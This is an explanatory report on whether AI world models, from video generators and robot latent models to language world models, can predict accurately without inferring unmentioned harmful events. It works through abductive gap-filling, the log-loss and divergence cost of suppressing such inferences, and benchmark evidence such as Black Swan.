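# Can world models predict well without inferring harmful events?

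## World models and what it means not to be told about an event

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how a situation changes over time, often depending on what someone does in it. Many world models can also take two observed moments and infer what probably happened between them. Suppose that at six o'clock a pan of oil is on a lit stove and the cook has gone out. At seven, the wall behind the stove is black and a fire crew is rolling up a hose in the driveway. Any competent observer would infer that there was a fire, even though nobody has mentioned one, because hardly anything else explains both scenes.

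No one minds if a model infers a kitchen fire, but the same ability will sometimes lead it to infer an injury, a car crash or an assault that no user mentioned. A developer might well prefer a model that predicts accurately without ever making such inferences. Whether anyone can build one depends a good deal on the type of model and on exactly what it has not been told.

### What a world model predicts

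The term "world model" has a long history and no settled meaning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave the controller a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Some researchers still use the term in a similarly narrow sense, for a learned function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Others mean something closer to a general-purpose simulator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation that captures enough of an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions, and contrasts it with a policy, which selects actions. In the kitchen, a policy would output a turn of the knob, while a world model would output what the kitchen is like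 afterwards.

Video generators, the compact models in robots and cars, and language models can all do this, but they predict events in different senses.

Given the opening seconds of a clip, a video generator produces frames that could plausibly follow. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates scenes that a user can explore and alter in real time, and the model in Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) generates video frame by frame while a user steers it with camera movements or robot commands. If such a model predicts a fire, it does so by generating orange pixels that spread up the wall, which doesn't require a label reading "fire". Zhu points out that a model that learned from video alone, with no record of the actions behind it, averages over whatever the people in its data did. Its prediction from the six o'clock kitchen therefore mixes kitchens where the cook came back in time with kitchens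 where nobody did. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats a video generator as only a candidate world model, since a convincing picture of the future doesn't establish that the model has captured what an action would change.

Robots and self-driving cars often use latent dynamics models, which can make predictions without generating images. An encoder compresses camera images and other readings into a latent state, a list of numbers the model uses to represent the situation. A second component predicts the next latent state from the current one and a candidate action. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC works this way. According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), which scales up the same approach, V-JEPA 2-AC's developers trained it first on more than a million hours of internet video and then on a small amount of robot data. The trained model could plan a robot arm's movements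 to reach the state shown in a goal image.

A latent model represents an event as a change in numbers, and whether those numbers reflect a fire depends on what information the encoder kept. In Zhu's extreme case, an encoder turns every situation into the same constant, so the next state is perfectly predictable but the encoder is useless. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* of a milder problem, in which compression loses information about a hazard or leaves it in a form that is hard to audit.

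Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is roughly a piece of a word. Their training text is full of events and their consequences, and Zhu argues that a model may pick up an implicit account of how things unfold by learning to continue it. Zhu adds that this does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of time. Some developers train models specifically to predict how events unfold. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language world model that uses the history of an interaction and an agent's latest action to predict, in text, what the agent will observe next, such as the response of a computer terminal or the state of a web page after a click. Because the predicted events are written as text, they are far easier to check than a list of numbers.

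The kinds of world model overlap. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes GAIA-1, a driving model that predicts in a latent space and then uses a separate decoder to render its predictions as video.

### Predicting forward and filling a gap

A model does forward prediction when it starts from the kitchen at six o'clock and estimates what comes next. Working out what happened between six and seven is gap inference, and the observed scenes at those two times are the boundary states.

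In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, said a world model should both predict plausible futures and estimate facts about the world that perception doesn't supply. One of the examples is a driver who hears metal smash nearby and knows at once that there has been an accident, without seeing the vehicles.

Some commercial products already fill gaps in video. A user can give Gemini Omni or Veo, two of Google's video generators, a first and last frame and get back a video that connects them (Google Cloud, *Generate videos using first and last video frames*). If someone uploaded the lit stove and the black wall and requested only a steady camera, the generator would have to put something in between. Robot researchers use a smaller version of the same idea, which Zhu calls an inverse dynamics model. It estimates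 which action took place from the observations before and after it.

Philosophers use the term abduction for this kind of reasoning, which goes from observations to the explanation that best accounts for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who comes into the kitchen one morning, finds a dirty plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar could have eaten there instead, but that explanation is more contrived. Unlike the premises of a deduction, these observations don't guarantee the conclusion, and new information can overturn it. In the stove case, if we learn that the owner makes films and hired the fire crew for the afternoon, the fire becomes doubtful, even though every original observation still stands.

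AI researchers have turned abduction into a test. Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, took the beginnings and endings of some 20,000 short stories and asked crowdworkers to fill in what happened in between. In their lead example Jenny leaves a window open a crack, goes to work and comes home to a mess. The most plausible explanation is a burglary, which neither observation mentions. If $O_1$ is the earlier observation, $O_2$ the later one and $h$ a hypothesis about the gap, then Bayes' rule gives

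$$P(h \mid O_1, O_2) \propto P(O_2 \mid h, O_1)\,P(h \mid O_1)$$

Both factors on the right are forward predictions. $P(h \mid O_1)$ is the probability of a fire given only the six o'clock kitchen, and $P(O_2 \mid h, O_1)$ is the probability of a black wall and a fire crew if a fire broke out. In an invented example, an unattended pan of oil leads to a fire 2 percent of the time, and 30 percent of those fires end with a black wall and a crew in the driveway at seven. Without a fire, that scene occurs on one in 100,000 evenings. The products are 0.006 for a fire and about 0.00001 for no fire, so the probability of a fire given both scenes is about 99.8 percent. A model can therefore rate the fire as unlikely at six and nearly certain at seven without inconsistency.

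The inference depends on both observations. Bhagavatula and colleagues illustrate this with Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. If we knew only that a shopper was frustrated, a rude cashier would be a good guess. We need both Carl's errand and his frustration to infer the right answer, that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. Likewise, a black wall by itself might be explained by paint or mould, but knowing that the stove was lit an hour earlier points to soot.

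### Three ways of not telling a model

"Nobody told the model about the fire" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The prompt may leave out the fire, as when a user uploads two frames and asks for a steady camera. The model has had every chance to learn about fires in training, and the frames contain evidence of this one. It therefore has almost everything it needs to infer the fire, and the only real doubt is whether it is good enough at abduction to do so.

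The training data may not mention this particular fire, perhaps because it broke out last night in a house nobody has written about. Most situations a deployed model faces are new in this sense, and a model that could infer only events already on record would be of little use as a predictor. The model can apply what it learned from other kitchens to this one. If a developer deliberately deletes reports of one event, related records such as an insurance claim or a road closure notice may remain in the data. The question is then whether the model can reconstruct the event from those records.

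Alternatively, a developer may remove every clip and sentence in which anything burns, even birthday candles. It is then unclear where an estimate of $P(h \mid O_1)$ would come from, or whether the model would form the hypothesis at all. Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who coined the word "abduction", used it for forming explanatory hypotheses, whereas modern writers mostly use it for choosing the best of those already available, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains. The encyclopedia also discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection that the chosen hypothesis may be merely "the best of a bad lot". A model trained without fires might settle on spilled black paint as the best explanation.

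A model might also be able to infer most of what happens in a fire from the data the developer left in, such as examples of hot oil smoking, ovens charring food, and people with hoses arriving at damaged buildings. How much it can infer is an empirical question, and probably depends on how broadly the developer defined "fire" when deciding what to remove. Examples of burnt toast, if kept, would still contain quite a lot of information about burning. Robot models can have similar gaps unintentionally when the recordings they learn from contain only successful tasks. Zhu cautions that the benefit of training an agent inside a learned model depends on that model's accuracy, particularly for sequences of events outside its training data.

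### Inferring, depicting and planning

In this report, a harmful event is one that injures or kills someone or does serious damage, whether or not anyone intended it. Accidents such as the stove fire or a crash on an icy road count, as do assaults. A model makes a harmful inference when it gives substantial probability to a harmful event that the input did not mention. "Harmful" describes the event, not the inference, which may be correct and may well do some good.

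A model that assigns 99.8 percent probability to a fire has inferred the fire, but it need not depict it. In a latent dynamics model, the inference may exist only as a pattern in the latent state that no one ever looks at. A model depicts the fire when it outputs a video of flames climbing the curtains or a sentence describing them. A generator could fill the gap between the two kitchen frames with an hour of sky over the house and a fire engine pulling in. That video would show nothing burning, though the model's prediction would still depend on a fire. A model can also depict a fire without inferring one from a gap, as when a user asks for a video of a kitchen fire.

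Planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. In the usual scheme, as Zhu describes it, an agent predicts the outcome of each of several candidate action sequences, picks the one that scores best on its objective, carries out the first step, and then plans again from what it observes. A household robot in the six o'clock kitchen would compare leaving the burner on with turning it off, and its world model would predict a possible fire if the burner stayed on. With an ordinary objective, the robot would turn the burner off. It would be planning the fire only if it made the same prediction and left the burner on because its objective scored a fire highly. In LeCun's design, the world model predicts outcomes, a separate cost module scores them for things like damage to the agent, and an actor module searches for actions with a low cost.

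Not every system separates prediction from action so clearly. Zhu describes world-action models, in which a single network may generate the future and the action together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of integration makes the boundary between prediction, evaluation and action less explicit. With such a model, it is harder to say that the harm appears only in the forecast and plays no part in the choice of action.

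Predicting harm is often the reason for having a world model. In an example from LeCun, a driver slows down at an intersection in case another car runs the stop sign. Latent safety filters, a type of robot controller, override actions that a world model predicts will end in failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe how this kind of prediction can be missing. As a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle, its internal state can stop tracking the obstacle's position. The model then predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may react too late to stop.

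## The argument that filling gaps makes harmful inference unavoidable

A robot that loses track of a half-hidden obstacle fails to predict a collision by accident. A developer who wanted a model that never inferred an injury or an assault would have to create a similar blind spot on purpose, while keeping the model accurate about everything else. There is a short argument that nobody can do this:

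1. A competent world model approximates the true distribution over what happened between two boundary states.
2. For some ordinary pairs of boundary states, harmful events are likely.
3. The model can reach those events even if nobody told it about them. So it infers harm.
4. What the model infers, it will also show or act on, unless its developers damage its competence. So harmful depiction and harmful planning are unavoidable too.

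The true distribution in premise 1 assigns everything that could have happened in the gap the probability that the evidence warrants. For the kitchen with a lit stove at six and a black wall at seven, it assigns about 99.8 percent to a fire and divides the rest among film shoots, spilled paint and other unlikely causes.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a model which leaves out harmful events will be wrong about some situations, but not that such a model is impossible to build. Premise 3 rules out the obvious way to build one, by keeping the relevant information from the model. If premise 3 is false for a model that never saw a fire in training, that model won't infer the fire, but it will also be inaccurate about what happened in this kitchen. So the practical question is how much accuracy a developer loses by preventing a model from inferring harmful events, and we can calculate that.

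### Why a competent model would approximate the truth

Developers train language models by scoring their predictions with log loss, which is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. If there was a fire, a model that gave it a 50 percent probability scores 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1 percent scores 6.9.

A forecaster can't improve its expected log loss by shading its probabilities up or down. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, which *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines as having its best expected value only when the forecaster states the true distribution. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives log loss and squared error as the two most common examples. If the truth is $P$ and the model states $Q$, the model's expected log loss exceeds the best achievable by

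$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (2019) describes its role. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) proves that reducing expected log loss is the same as reducing the divergence. This is the main reason to believe premise 1, though real models fall short of the ideal, and those that learn only from successful attempts tend to predict success too often.

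Most training rewards forward prediction, whereas premise 1 is about filling gaps. Bayes' rule connects the two, as it did in the kitchen example. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) applied this to stories with a missing middle. One story opens with a hungry cat and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry; in the missing sentence, she eats a mouse. An ordinary language model's forward predictions already determine how likely that sentence is. Getting the model to produce middles with the right probabilities is harder, because it writes from left to right and the calculation covers every possible middle, so Hu and colleagues had to train their model further. A model can therefore have all the information needed for an inference and still not make it when asked for the missing sentence.

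### What it costs to rule harm out

Let $p$ be the true probability, given the boundary states, that the event in the gap is harmful. Suppose a developer forces a model to give all harmful events zero probability. When a harmful event occurs, the model's log loss is $-\ln 0$, which is infinite. Its expected log loss is therefore infinite whenever $p$ is above zero, even if $p$ is one in a billion. This result is not much use because it is the same for the burnt kitchen and for a living room where somebody has moved a chair, even though a harmful event is much more likely in the kitchen.

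Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction gives a finite answer. The divergence of the model from the truth, $D(Q \,\|\, P)$, averages over the events that the model produces instead of the events that happen. Let $P^+$ be the true distribution after we delete the harmful events and scale up the harmless ones to fill the space. For any harmless event $x$, $P(x) = (1-p)\,P^+(x)$. The model $Q$ contains only harmless events, so we can substitute this into the definition:

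$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{(1-p)\,P^+(x)} = -\ln(1-p) + D(Q \,\|\, P^+)$$

A divergence is never negative, so the model's divergence from the true distribution is at least $-\ln(1-p)$. The divergence equals that minimum only if $Q$ equals $P^+$, meaning that the model drops the harmful events and keeps the harmless ones in their original proportions.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, proved the same identity for language models whose answers pass through a safety filter. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, reached the same optimum when looking for the smallest change that would stop a model from producing unwanted text. Both groups measured distance from the original model rather than from the real world, but the algebra is the same.

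These distances are in nats, which use natural logarithms, whereas bits use base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. It is the information we gain when we learn that an event with a probability of $1/e$, or about 37 percent, has occurred.

The minimum distance is 0.01 nats when $p$ is 0.01, 0.69 nats when $p$ is 0.5, and 4.6 nats when $p$ is 0.99. The larger the distance, the easier it is to tell the model's harmless stories apart from real life. If 100 unrelated gaps each have a 1 percent chance of hiding something harmful, all of them will turn out harmless about 37 percent of the time, so 100 harmless stories in a row from a model would not look unusual. If the chance is 50 percent, ten harmless outcomes in a row happen less than once in a thousand tries. At 99 percent, a single harmless outcome happens once in a hundred tries.

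A developer is more likely to make harmful events very improbable than strictly impossible, and then the expected log loss is finite. Suppose the model gives them a total probability of 0.001 whatever the evidence, and otherwise keeps the right proportions. The extra expected log loss is

$$p \ln \frac{p}{0.001} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{0.999}$$

This is about 0.014 nats when $p$ is 0.01 and 1.46 nats when $p$ is 0.3. In the second case, the probability the model assigns to what happened is, on geometric average, about 4.3 times too low.

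| True probability of harm | Minimum divergence of model from truth if harm gets zero (nats) | Extra expected log loss if harm gets 0.001 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Suppressing harmful inferences therefore reduces predictive accuracy only slightly where harm is unlikely, but substantially where the evidence points to it. The same pattern holds under squared error, where the penalty is always finite, unlike under logarithmic scoring. Giving harm zero probability raises the expected squared error by $p^2$, which is 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.01 and 0.98 when $p$ is 0.99. Lee and colleagues also show that switching from the original distribution to the filtered one changes the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, by at most the probability removed. Removing 1 percent therefore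 changes the average by at most one percentage point.

Suppressing a harmful inference adds little log loss when harm is improbable, but then there is little to suppress, since a harmful inference requires substantial probability and 1 percent hardly counts. When harm is likely, even a fairly accurate model has to infer it. For example, if the true probability of harm is 50 percent and the model is allowed at most 0.1 nats of extra expected log loss, it must give harm a probability of at least 29 percent.

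All of these losses are minimums, and a clumsy method can cause larger ones. Zhang and colleagues tested training methods that lower the probability of unwanted text without controlling which text becomes more likely instead. One method made a model repeat words 17 times as often on one dataset and 38 times as often on another.

A forecast error that is small in nats can also lead to a terrible decision, because nats don't measure what is at stake. At six o'clock, with the oil on the stove and the cook out, the chance of a fire is only 2 percent, and a model that rules it out is just 0.02 nats from the truth. But if a fire would do \$50,000 of damage, a 2 percent chance of one is an expected loss of \$1,000, which turning a knob would avoid.

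### Whether harm is ever likely enough

Premise 2 needs only some ordinary pairs of states to point to harm, and the kitchen example seems to be one. A sceptic might reply that the past is always too uncertain for any pair to do this. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026), a project on reconstructing what people have just done in a room, describes inference from a single ordinary photograph as "structurally underdetermined", because an unbounded number of past events could have produced the same picture.

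That is true of exact sequences of events but much less so of broad kinds of event. Countless different fires could have blackened the wall, differing slightly in when they started and how they spread. Each is extremely improbable, but together they account for 99.8 percent of the probability. The same project also adds thermal and ultraviolet images, which make the recent past much easier to infer because they pick up traces that last for seconds or minutes after someone touches an object. Soot is a longer-lasting trace. The earlier boundary state helps too, because it rules out anything that had already happened by six.

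So $p$ depends on the pair of states and can be anywhere between 0 and 1. For most pairs of moments in most homes, it is presumably close to 0. The argument doesn't depend on harm being common, but the rarity of harm limits how often a developer would face the larger drawbacks in the table.

### Competence in some domains only

Zhu points out that a model need only reproduce the properties of reality that matter for its purpose, as a weather model does for the atmosphere. A robot that folds shirts, for example, has little need for an accurate model of car crashes to do its job well.

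The best theoretical support for premise 1 leaves room for this objection. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ steps. They assume that the agent achieves each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability that the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

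$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals: having the result occur at most $k$ times in a series of tries, or more than $k$ times. A capable agent picks the easier goal, so the value of $k$ at which it switches shows roughly how often the result occurs. In a small simulated world with 20 states, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

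If leaving the stove burner on leads to a fire 2 percent of the time, the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and $\delta$ is 0.1, the formula gives an error of up to 2.1 percentage points. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude an agent whose behaviour treats fires as impossible. For a result that occurs half the time, the error is at most 7.5 points, so the agent can't be ignorant of it. Richens and colleagues note that agents may leave rare transitions unlearned, and they prove that an agent interested only in immediate results need not have a world model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

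The objection is stronger when loss is averaged over many gaps. Suppose that one in every thousand gaps a model fills resembles the burnt kitchen, with a 99 percent chance of harm, and that harm is negligible in the rest. Holding the predicted probability of harm at 0.001 would add 6.8 nats of expected loss in that one case but only about 0.007 nats per gap overall. A benchmark's average score would barely change, so by that measure the developer would have suppressed harmful inference with almost no effect on prediction.

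How much this matters depends on who is using the model. The developer of the shirt-folding robot can probably rule out most harmful events and lose nothing, though scorching by an iron may be an exception. But researchers at the University of York point out that in driving, robotics and healthcare, engineers must reason about what could happen when sensors degrade or rare events coincide, as well as about what is likely. Models in those fields are there to handle the rare cases. The developer of a general-purpose video generator can't choose the frames people upload. The objection therefore succeeds for narrow models but makes little difference to the broad ones that developers are now building.

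### Coarse predictions

A model might also avoid harmful inference by being vague. Instead of inferring a fire, it could correctly infer that something damaged the wall. Zhu's definition allows this, since models may describe the world at different levels of abstraction. If we sort all possible events into broad categories and ask the model only for the probability of each category, its answers can be exactly right even if it never distinguishes fires from spilled paint.

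A model that infers only that something damaged the wall has difficulty with the next prediction, such as whether the kitchen will smell of smoke. In an invented example, 95 percent of kitchen fires leave a smell of smoke, only one in ten damaged walls is the result of a fire, and no other kind of damage smells of smoke. This model would put the chance of a smell at around 10 percent, while a model that had inferred the fire would correctly put it at about 95 percent. The first model's expected log loss on this question is about 2 nats higher, and it would do badly for the same reason at predicting whether the wiring is safe or the cook is in hospital.

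A developer could fix these errors by letting the model track whatever distinguishes walls that will smell of smoke from walls that won't, but the model would then have effectively inferred a fire, even if it didn't label it as one. A model can leave a detail vague without losing accuracy only if none of its later predictions depend on that detail. That may well be true for a delivery robot that only has to detect whether the hallway is clear, but not for a model that an insurer uses to work out what happened.

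### One plausible story

Someone who asks a video generator to connect two frames usually wants one good video, not the probabilities of all the others. The generator could therefore pick a harmless story whenever one is available.

Theorists have found that producing valid outputs is much easier than covering the full range of them. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a program that sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must produce new ones. They prove that a program can eventually do this for any countable collection of possible sets, as long as it doesn't have to cover the whole range. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) adds that requirement and shows that the task becomes much harder. By analogy, a generator could produce valid videos forever without showing a fire.

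The objection works well when harmless stories are reasonably likely, but a generator restricted to unlikely stories ends up far from the true distribution. Suppose the stories fall into separate kinds, where kind $k$ has true probability $\pi_k$. *CoDMD* (2026), which presents a method for training fast video generators, proves that a generator which reproduces only kind $k$ lies $-\ln \pi_k$ nats from the full distribution. A generator limited to one kind therefore gets closest by reproducing the most probable one. For the burnt kitchen, that is the fire, at a distance of 0.002 nats. A generator restricted to harmless stories would be more than 6 nats away, because those stories are so unlikely given the black wall and the fire crew.

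A generator that keeps only the likeliest kind of story can show harm more or less often than it occurs. If a fire has a probability of 60 percent and a single kind of harmless story has the other 40, the generator will show a fire every time. If the 60 percent is instead split evenly among three kinds of accident, the harmless story is the likeliest kind, and the generator will never show an accident. Its output depends on how the probability of harm is divided among kinds of accident, as well as on the total.

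Something similar happens in practice when developers speed up a slow video generator. They often train a smaller or quicker "student" to imitate it by minimising the divergence of the student from the original. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Forcing Distillation*, explain that this calculation uses only videos the student already produces, so if it stops producing some kind of video, nothing in the training pushes it to start again. The resulting students are fast, but their videos are noticeably less varied. Chen and colleagues restored much of the variety by using real videos in part of the calculation and training for 100 to 300 extra steps. *BiWM* (2026), which describes a video world model that users can steer, adds a term for the opposite divergence because the usual one alone tends to drop possibilities, which can make scenes gradually stop moving.

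These developers were trying to recover lost variety in general, and none of them tested the effect on harmful events. Their work does show that a video generator can leave out many possibilities and still produce convincing output, which supports the objection. It also shows that developers consider these omissions a fault and put effort into fixing them.

A single story is much less useful for planning. In the most plausible story of the hour after six o'clock, nothing in the kitchen burns. A household robot that planned from that story alone would leave the burner on. To weigh a 2 percent risk of fire against the effort of crossing the room, it needs the probability of a fire as well as an example of what might happen.

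### The premises that need evidence

No calculation of this kind can establish premise 3. The formulas give how much worse a model's predictions get if it fails to infer a harmful event, but a model may fail anyway because it isn't capable enough or because its training data lacks something essential. In *ScratchWorld* (2026), a test of whether models can work out the consequences of executable rules, seven models reported a causal event in 1.4 percent of cases, although half the cases contained one. Models that miss so many events when given the rules could presumably miss a fire too. Experiments would have to test whether they do, and whether removing information from the training data makes them miss it more reliably.

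Premise 4 is also empirical and doesn't follow from premises 1 to 3. The divergence measures the probabilities a model assigns, which don't determine what appears on a screen or which action a planner selects. A generator might infer a fire and still leave the gap unfilled. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee safety, because a system can still make errors when it evaluates its options or acts. By the same reasoning, an accurate prediction of harm doesn't have to lead to harm.

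## How well models infer an event they did not see

The argument assumes a competent model, so we need to know how well models infer events they did not see. Researchers have tested this mostly on everyday events, first in short written stories and later in video.

### Stories with a missing middle

Bhagavatula and colleagues built a test from short stories in which a model reads the beginning and the ending and picks the more plausible of two middles. Guessing would get about 50 percent right. In 2019, their best model scored 68.9 percent and people scored 91.4. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 both scored 87.2 percent. Language models are already close to people on short stories like these.

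Picking from two options is easier than coming up with the right explanation unaided. The survey also covers a medical test in which models rank possible diagnoses for a patient. GPT-5.4 ranked the correct diagnosis first about 80 percent of the time and in its top three 98.7 percent of the time. The top-three figure matters because a harmful inference needn't be the model's first choice, and ranking near the top may be enough.

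Both models did much worse on True Detective, a set of mystery puzzles. GPT-4o solved 39.7 percent and GPT-5.4 solved 42.9 percent, compared with 47 percent for the average person and over 80 percent for the best human solvers. *AbductionBench* (2026) describes how the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna failed on one of these puzzles, a murder in a department store with four suspects. Each step of its reasoning helped, but it never made the final elimination and named the wrong person. These scores don't suggest that a model would overlook a murder, because the puzzle states that there was one. Puzzles of this kind also usually have a misleading obvious answer, whereas the obvious answer in the burnt kitchen is correct.

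### One event missing from a video

With video, a model also has to recognise what is in the boundary states before it can explain them. In visual abductive reasoning, a model watches a sequence of events with one blanked out and writes a sentence describing the missing event. That event can be anywhere in the sequence, including the start or the end. The main dataset has 8,606 examples from 3,718 videos, with about four events per video. Software scores each answer by its similarity to a reference sentence. One common measure, CIDEr, counts shared phrases and gives more credit for distinctive ones.

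Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AbductiveMLLM*, built a system for this task. It captions the visible events and then has GPT-4o-mini make many guesses about the missing one. Another component turns the scenes and the guesses into lists of numbers, or vectors, and scores each guess $h$ by

$$\cos(x_{\text{before}} + x_h,\; x_{\text{after}})$$

The score is high if adding the guess to the earlier scene produces something like the later scene. This score roughly corresponds to $P(O_2 \mid h, O_1)$ in Bayes' rule. The three best guesses go to a small vision-language model, which takes video and text as input and writes the final answer. Chang and colleagues also trained an image generator alongside this model to produce images of the missing event.

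The full system scored 57.0 on CIDEr. The same vision-language model scored 50.8 when trained on the task without these additions, and 29.3 with no special training. Adding only the image generator raised the score from 50.8 to 55.0, so learning to generate an image of the event seems to help the model describe it a little better.

People scored 147.8 on CIDEr, but much of their large lead may come from differences in wording. In one example, a man throws a frisbee for his dog, something happens that the model can't see, and then he wipes the frisbee off. The reference answer is that he threw it again and the dog returned it. GPT-4o-mini, whose average CIDEr score was 7.3, wrote that the dog and its owner were training or playing with a frisbee, which is vague but hardly wrong. On BERTScore, which compares meanings more than exact words, the full system scored 36.8 and people scored 40.6.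 None of these measures gives the percentage of events that a model gets wrong.

### When the missing event is a surprise

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) has thousands of them about 1,655 short videos of things going wrong, taken from a collection of YouTube "fail" clips. It is more relevant to inferring harmful events than a test about frisbees, because its videos range from road accidents to pranks and the missing event is often a fall or a crash.

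Each clip is divided into a normal opening, a surprising event and an outcome. In the Forecaster task, a model sees only the opening and predicts what comes next. In the Detective task, it sees the opening and the outcome and infers the middle, which is gap inference. In the Reporter task, it sees the whole clip. The Detective task has three versions, in which the model chooses among three descriptions of the middle, judges a single description as right or wrong, or writes its own.

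The wrong options are well chosen because a model that used only the opening would often rate one as plausible. Annotators watched each opening and wrote three guesses about what would happen. They then watched the outcome, rejected the guesses it ruled out and wrote replacements. The rejected guesses became wrong options, and the remaining guesses and the replacements became right answers. When there were too few rejected guesses, GPT-4o turned a caption of the opening into an extra wrong option.

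This procedure also means that the "right" answer is an explanation that fits both boundary states but may not be what happened. That is reasonable for testing premise 1, which is about the probabilities that the evidence supports.

| Percentage correct | Middle hidden, three options | Middle hidden, yes or no | Whole clip, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| VideoChat2 | 29.9 | 63.0 | 51.6 |
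| LLaVA-Video | 55.9 | 59.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 63.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 62.4 | 79.3 |
| People | 90.0 | 85.3 | 95.3 |

The human figures are the better of two students' scores, so they are closer to an upper limit than an average. The yes-or-no questions don't seem to separate good models from bad ones. VideoChat2, an open model that did worst on the multiple-choice questions, did practically as well on these as the best model. (Its multiple-choice score is low partly because more than a third of its answers were unreadable.)

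These models all date from 2024, so their scores are best treated as a minimum for what models can do now. *SPIKE-RL* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, reports that the newer Qwen2.5-VL scored 67.2 percent on *Black Swan*, and 69.5 percent when it concentrated on the most surprising parts of each clip. But the scores the paper lists for older models match their scores on the whole-clip task, so these results probably don't measure progress on inferring the hidden middle.

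Human raters scored written answers from GPT-4o and from people for correctness, out of 5. For predicting what would follow a clip's opening, GPT-4o scored 3.72 and people scored 3.38. For inferring the hidden middle, GPT-4o scored 3.41 and people scored 4.11. The exact figures are uncertain because the human answers covered only 20 clips, but GPT-4o seems to have been better at thinking of things that might happen next than at finding the one that also explained the outcome.

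#### Seeing, following and reasoning

A model might fail to infer a crash because it reasons badly or because it failed to detect a dented car. Chinchure and colleagues tried to separate these causes by testing LLaVA-Video, an open model, on 150 of the multiple-choice Detective questions. It got 58.6 percent right from the video alone. Adding human descriptions of the opening and the outcome, which should make up for poor perception, raised its score to 65.0 percent. Also adding a human account of how the two scenes differed, which the researchers call comprehension, raised it to 68.6 percent.

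People scored about 90 percent on the task as a whole, which leaves a gap of about 21 points. Weak reasoning probably explains most of the gap, although written descriptions also leave out details that a person would see. Help with comprehension improved the score by only about five questions, and some of that help may have nearly given away the answer. In one clip, for example, a man lifts a box of wine bottles and the other boxes fall to the floor. The human-written comparison of the two scenes mentioned that the shelf appeared to have tipped over, which is most of what the model had to infer.

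Models may also have information that they fail to use when asked directly. Ravi and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-VL could find the moment when a "fail" clip goes wrong. When they had it rate frames for surprise, it came within a quarter of a second of that moment 6.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. They then had the same model write guesses about what would happen next, and used KL divergence to measure how much each new frame shifted the model's probabilities for those guesses. The largest shift fell within a quarter of a second of the right moment 60 percent of the time, with no further training. People came that close 62.1 percent of the time, but did much better than the model when the researchers allowed a full second. The event was visible, so the test did not measure inference about unseen events, but the result is a reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof that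 a model lacks information about what happened.

The *Black Swan* scores probably also understate how often models realise that something bad happened, because many questions depend on details. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying towards a woman. Every model got a question about the hidden middle of the clip wrong, because answering it required knowing that the woman fell and the man didn't. A model could easily get this wrong even if it had correctly inferred that somebody fell.

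### Cause and effect in video generators

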